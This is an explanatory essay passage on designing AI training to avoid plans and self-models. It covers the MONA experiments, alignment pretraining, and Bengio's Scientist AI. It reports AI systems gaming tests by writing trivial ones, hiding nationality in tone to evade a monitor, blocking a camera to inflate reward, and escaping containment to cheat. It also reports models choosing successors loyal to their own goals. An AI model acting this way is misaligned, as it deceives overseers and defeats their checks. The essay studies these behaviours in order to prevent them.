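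Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might also infer how people are evaluating or using it from the limits of its own knowledge. For example, if a prompt mentions a recent election that the model has no record of, the model has reason to conclude that its training ended some time ago.

They also tested whether training a model to predict its own answers increased this awareness, using the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tasks about a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The trained models improved at predicting their own next tokens, a task that closely resembled their training, but did not consistently improve on the other tasks. The models also showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of themselves or deliberately underperforming on a test. Training in one kind of self-knowledge therefore did little to improve the others, which is consistent with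 the unrelated directions that Bozoukov and colleagues found for different habits.

The scoring argument suggests that training would reward a model for recognising tests if its graders used different rules. In reinforcement learning, every reply receives a score, so a model gains nothing by predicting whether a reply will be scored. But suppose a correct answer earns one point, and half of the graders deduct a point for mistakes while the other half don't. A model that is 30% confident of an answer would average −0.05 points by always answering and zero by always declining. If it could tell the graders apart, it would answer only when mistakes carried no penalty and average 0.15 points.

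Training of this kind would favour noticing clues about who is grading and how. None of these experiments tested that prediction. If it is right, the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose would weaken the pressure to infer the grader's rules, because the model could read the penalty for a mistake in the question.

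## Whether tasks can be designed to avoid these structures

A developer who wants to keep a structure out of a network could try choosing tasks that don't reward it. One reason is fear of scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden plan over many steps. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made this case most fully. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that capable agents will tend to protect themselves and seek power because both help with almost any goal. Bengio's September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

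Another reason is predictability. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that reinforcement learning can find strategies that experts don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins must be good even if nobody understands it. But when people can only roughly specify what they want, a strategy they don't understand might score highly because it is brilliant or because it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

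Some philosophers also want to avoid creating systems whose moral status is in doubt. In 2021 Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. He lists a conscious self-model among the conditions for suffering.

None of these reasons counts against world-models in general, and some researchers want better ones for safety. Richens and colleagues note that access to an agent's world-model would help people predict how it will behave in settings where mistakes are dangerous. Bengio wants an AI system with an excellent world-model to predict whether other systems' actions would cause harm. So people most want to avoid long-range plans and self-models.

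### An argument in four premises

The hope of avoiding a structure through the choice of task rests on four premises:

1. Training forces a network to make only the distinctions that its task rewards.
2. Some useful tasks don't reward the unwanted structure.
3. Nothing else brings the structure in, such as broad pretraining, the reuse of features learned for another purpose, or the network's architecture.
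4. Developers can check that the structure is absent.

Nayebi's theorems and the result on myopic agents support the premise about forced distinctions. But a network may also represent things its task doesn't force it to. For example, the Overcooked agents that couldn't assign jobs still encoded some information about their partners' speeds.

Some useful tasks don't reward plans or self-models. In predicting a protein's folded shape, for example, the network doesn't choose a course of action, and no fact about the network affects the answer. But designers can easily misjudge which tasks qualify. The chess network Leela learned to look ahead without any delayed reward, because scoring each answer immediately still rewards planning if a good answer requires working out what happens next.

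For general-purpose models, the weakest premise is that only the task brings in the structure. Before a developer chooses the final training task, such a model has already been trained on many accounts of people planning, deceiving and describing themselves. Gemma-2-2B planned on some programming problems before it was trained to follow instructions. Features learned for one purpose also serve others. Largely the same attention heads track false beliefs and outdated photographs, so removing every story about a mistaken character from the training data would probably leave much of the mechanism in place. Architecture matters too, since a memory laid out like a Sokoban board makes a route easy to store. The premise is much more plausible for a small network trained from scratch on one kind of data.

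Checking that a structure is absent is harder than finding one. The Sokoban agent stores its plan by location, so an auditor who had probed only for its action at a given future step would have missed the plan. Behavioural tests can also miss a plan, because a given test may never bring it out and a capable model may recognise the test. Developers can more realistically check something narrower, such as whether a particular fact affects a particular decision.

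### Failing to select for a structure and selecting against it

Removing the reward for a structure is different from penalising the structure, as the delivery robot shows. Without a battery gauge, tracking its charge raised its on-time deliveries from 60% to 75%. Suppose a developer wants a robot that doesn't track its charge, and deducts 0.2 from its score whenever a probe finds a record of the charge in its memory. Its average score is then:

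| What the robot does | No gauge | Gauge fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no record of its charge | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Keeps a record that the probe can read | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Keeps a record that the probe can't read | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without the gauge, the penalty selects for a hidden record, which is worse than an open one for a developer who wants to understand the robot. The gauge removes the benefit of keeping a record, and therefore of hiding one. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive.

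Removing the reward for a structure does not train a system to lose one it already has. A robot that learned to track its charge before the developer fitted the gauge could keep doing so indefinitely. A developer who starts from a pretrained model and only removes incentives should therefore expect much of what pretraining produced to survive.

### Short horizons and an overseer's approval

The most developed attempt to shorten an agent's horizon is MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of present and future rewards,

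$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. MONA adjusts it to increase only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only those whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write tests for a program and then write the program. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for passing them. Nobody scored the tests on how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9, and the model's programs pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, because they lead to an average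 total reward of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough ones. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.9 either way, so training favours neither kind unless the overseer also rewards coverage.

The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that all had the same correct output and so were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. Models in both groups tried writing such trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the team had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

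In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team designed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the team swapped only the nationalities, this model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

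In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. This is evidence against the idea that the monitor taught the model to hide the information. The team suspects that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality and that this shaped what it tried. If so, its use of tone came partly from earlier training rather than from the task.

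The third experiment used a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score with two boxes. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in two takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 without blocking the camera and 1.70 with it. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera, but the fully myopic agent with good approval did not.

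Farquhar and colleagues then made the approval less accurate by adding noise. Agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but over a range of horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera. This suggests a compromise in which training counts real rewards for a few steps and relies on approval beyond that. However, a developer would have to find the safe range, and in a realistic task they wouldn't know the trick in advance.

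#### What MONA leaves in place

MONA depends on approval that isn't based on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewritten loan application by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model soon learned to encode nationality in a way that influenced the copy. A prediction market could cause a similar problem, because traders who noticed the trick would correctly predict that it would earn a high reward. The safest approval comes from an overseer who asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most.

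"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proved that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action sound sensible. It can also cheat within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the stored answer.

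MONA also doesn't remove planning. A pretrained model may already plan, and predicting which actions an overseer will find useful may itself reward thinking ahead. Farquhar and colleagues measured the agents' behavior but didn't look for plans inside them. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the main grid agent was a table of values with no network to examine. Their experiments are good evidence that shortening the horizon can stop training from reinforcing certain multi-step tricks, but not that the resulting agents contain no plans.

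Systems trained with MONA miss good strategies that no overseer would have recognised, such as AlphaGo's move. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could still mostly detect and correct. They proposed it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Narrow tasks and supplied facts

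A simpler approach is to train a system for one job. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's data to a single field and its actions to a single device, such as a car or a drug-discovery robot. A system that has never seen text about people or AI has little data that could teach it to deceive anyone or describe itself.

Narrow training does much less to prevent planning. The Sokoban agents and Leela are about as narrow as AI systems get, and both show signs of planning because their one task rewards it. Narrow systems can also be brittle, like the taxi-route networks that failed when forced to take detours. How a narrow system is made also matters. Bengio and colleagues mention distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger, general one. This can pass on useful generalisation, but it might also pass on habits the narrow task would never have produced.

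Developers can also supply hidden facts as inputs, as with the battery gauge, so the network does not have to infer or store them.

However, the input has to be dependable. If the gauge fails on 10% of the robot's returns during training, and the robot can tell when it has failed, tracking the charge adds 1.5 percentage points overall (10% of the 15-point difference). That may be enough for training to favour it. If the gauge never fails in training but fails in use, the robot has no other way to determine its charge. Many important facts, such as what another person intends, can't be supplied as inputs because no instrument measures them.

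Even when designers supply a fact directly, the system still acts on it. The robot with a gauge has no learned self-model, but its behaviour still depends on its own condition. Someone worried about moral status might reasonably ask why a fact computed inside the network should matter more than the same fact supplied by a sensor.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Language models learn about AI partly from science fiction and researchers' warnings. In 2025 Alex Turner used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each.

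For one model, they filtered out general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main training data, which they replaced with other documents. They trained two further models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. In one, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

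| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text only slightly preferred the good option. Adding good examples helped far more than removing AI text did. The team wrote thousands of documents for each scenario in the first column, so the 9% there could partly reflect memorised answers. The 6% in the last column can't, because the team wrote no documents for those scenarios.

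The effect survived further training. After the same assistant training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This fits a 2025 finding by Jiaming Ji and colleagues that language models tend to revert to habits from pretraining. Surprisingly, the model given bad examples also made fewer bad choices after assistant training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure can make a behaviour easier for later training to target.

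Adding good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Adding them only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to restart pretraining.

These results concern choices, not self-models. A model could pick the good option because it has learned how AI assistants behave in stories, just as it could predict a detective's behaviour without being a detective. The most effective version also gave the model more text about AI, and so more material for forming a picture of what it is. Even the filtered model later learns to speak as an assistant, which gives it another source for such a picture. Filtering might reduce what a model says about itself, but an observer would learn nothing from this about its moral status and could lose some of the evidence.

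### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI proposal keeps the world-model and tries to leave out the goals and the self. In the 2025 version, one component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Bengio and colleagues say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. They try to remove the goals and restrict the actions to reporting probabilities.

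The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. An agent, by contrast, needs some lasting record of its goals. A user can also ask the system what would happen in a world where nobody ever reads the answer, which rules out a self-fulfilling forecast.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a more formal design built around a network called the Predictor. Its training data records ordinary text as a report that somebody made a claim. If an article states that a drug is safe, the data records that the article states this. Whether the drug is safe remains a separate, unobserved fact whose probability the Predictor must estimate. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them.

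Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, and developers can't choose between versions of it based on which works out best in use. A separate program handles any actions, and it withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, adds that the Predictor never learns to play a role in conversation. It would therefore lack the single assistant character that a chatbot's self-descriptions are tied to.

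#### The safety bound

The 2026 paper defines a dangerous Predictor as one that would cause serious harm even with the safeguard in place, which would require it to underestimate the harm across many related questions. The central result is

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R,$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks with about the same training loss, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply this share. If one network in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

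Bengio and colleagues don't measure $R$ or $C$, but they argue that both should be small. They expect a small $R$ because coordinated errors are rare among random networks. They expect a small $C$ because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous networks only by accident.

The assumption about $C$ is a numerical version of the premise that nothing else introduces the structure. A good Predictor has to forecast what companies, criminals and other AI systems will do, so it needs to represent plans and deception. If training could easily apply the same machinery to the Predictor's own answers, $C$ might be large without any reward for harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to either distort many answers consistently, which would worsen its training loss, or reveal its aims in its written explanations of them. They concede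 that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words.

The Predictor also needs some self-representation, because it must be able to forecast the effects of releasing its own answers. A published forecast of a bank run, for example, could cause one. The Predictor therefore has to represent its answers as causes of events, which could meet the working definition of a self-model. Bengio's team now propose to leave out any stake in the outcome and any memory of earlier questions, which is a more modest aim than leaving out a self.

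#### Objections to the design

Raymond D, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that the 2025 paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A network that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone plays the move it rates highest. Raymond D also expects a powerful generator of theories to form theories about itself.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter agrees that there is a spectrum and argues that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over longer periods and lets the system interact closely with the world. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would be at the dangerous end, and one scored only on its own outputs would be at the other. This seems a better account than a strict division, and it matches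 the evidence on task demands. Playing whichever move a classifier rates highest makes the combined system act like an agent, but training did not select the classifier for its success at steering events.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that honest answers can be dangerous too. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. Bengio's team would rely on the safeguard to block such an answer, but the safeguard uses the same Predictor to recognise the danger. Their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor.

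As of 2026, Scientist AI is mainly a theory with a research programme behind it. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting text into reported claims but gives no finished method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's core components. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about $35 million, whereas training a system to match the leading models would cost billions.

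### A laboratory assistant built in two ways

Suppose a laboratory wants to know why some bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic. The bacteria may be pumping the drug out of their cells or making an enzyme that destroys it. The laboratory could train an agent to investigate for 60 days and reward it if its explanation passes a final test.

This task combines many of the demands that seem to favour plans and self-models. The reward comes late, and the agent can use up samples it will need later. It may have to work out whether the incubator is contaminated and whether its own last procedure was the cause. It has to judge whether it knows enough to stop. If staff must approve its orders, it also benefits from predicting what they will approve. If the laboratory's director scores its report, it benefits from predicting what will impress the director.

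Alternatively, the laboratory could train a network only to predict the results of single experiments from records of past ones. A separate program would then calculate how much each possible experiment is likely to reveal, and a scientist would choose one. Bengio and colleagues proposed this division of labour in 2025. The expected information from an experiment is

$$H(\text{result}) - \sum_t P(t)\, H(\text{result} \mid t),$$

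where $t$ ranges over the theories, $P(t)$ is the probability of each, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits.

Suppose the two theories are equally likely. One experiment adds a chemical that blocks the pumps. The network predicts that this would make the antibiotic work again with probability 0.9 if the pump theory is right and 0.1 if the enzyme theory is right, so the experiment provides 0.53 bits of information on average. Another experiment doubles the dose, which would work with probability 0.6 if the pump theory is right and 0.5 if the enzyme theory is right. It provides only 0.007 bits on average, so the program ranks the pump blocker first.

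The network still needs a good model of bacteria and may need to infer hidden contamination from odd results. But its training does not reward it for favoring one experiment over another, keeping samples for later or impressing the director. The project's memory is kept in the laboratory's records, which anyone can read.

Ranking single steps by the information they provide has a drawback when an experiment needs preparation. The laboratory could spend two weeks breeding bacteria without the pump gene, then test the antibiotic on them. If a given result has a probability of 0.99 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other, the test provides 0.92 bits of information. Breeding the bacteria provides none, so a program that ranks single steps will always put it last.

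A scientist could get around this by entering the breeding and the test as one candidate. The laboratory could also have the program search through sequences of experiments. The system would then be planning, but in code that people can inspect. If the program then carries out the best sequence, adds the results to the records and starts again, the laboratory has built a long-running agent. But nobody has trained the network itself on whether the project succeeds, so this agent is further from the dangerous end of the spectrum than the first one.

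MONA is a compromise. The laboratory would train an agent by rewarding each step it chooses according to how useful a scientist thinks that step will be. Breeding the bacteria would earn approval because the scientist can see its purpose. The agent would miss any series of experiments whose purpose no scientist could recognise in advance.

Researchers in the field want some features of both systems. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls for AI that reasons over days to months and learns from sparse, delayed results, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Leaving that choice to scientists limits what the AI can do. But if developers train it on the delayed results of its own suggestions, they bring back much of the pressure to plan.

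### The demand for long-running agents

Many customers want a system that can finish a day's work unattended, which a predictor that waits for a person at every step can't do. In his 2026 conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio says agents' abilities have grown rapidly partly because automating human tasks is commercially valuable. He told Wiblin that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that he is working on an agentic version of Scientist AI. It would choose actions using the Predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely.

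*AI Safety* (2026) describes a less ambitious arrangement in which a separate agent does the work and the Predictor supervises it. If the agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would first forecast the consequences. This could meet the commercial demand, and the Predictor would limit the damage done by any plans and self-models that the agent's own training had favoured, but the agent could still have them.

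LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of predictions, it may not hold for a business that needs an AI to act. Bengio expects the agentic version to keep the Predictor's guarantees, but the published proof doesn't extend to it. An agent that compares long sequences of actions would also be planning, whether or not it did so inside one network.

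MONA fits the demand better than it might seem to, because it requires approval only during training, and a trained agent could work all day without asking anyone. It would compete badly only where overseers can't understand the best strategy, but companies would probably have the most to gain from ordinary training in those cases.

Competition could also undo some of the benefit of a safer method. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if systems trained without outcome rewards are less capable for the same compute, developers who must reach a fixed level of ability will use more compute, which may itself make agency more likely to emerge. Nobody has measured the net effect. Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems. Wiblin doubted this because companies would then already have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published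 the mathematics and that companies under competitive pressure concentrate on small improvements to their existing methods.
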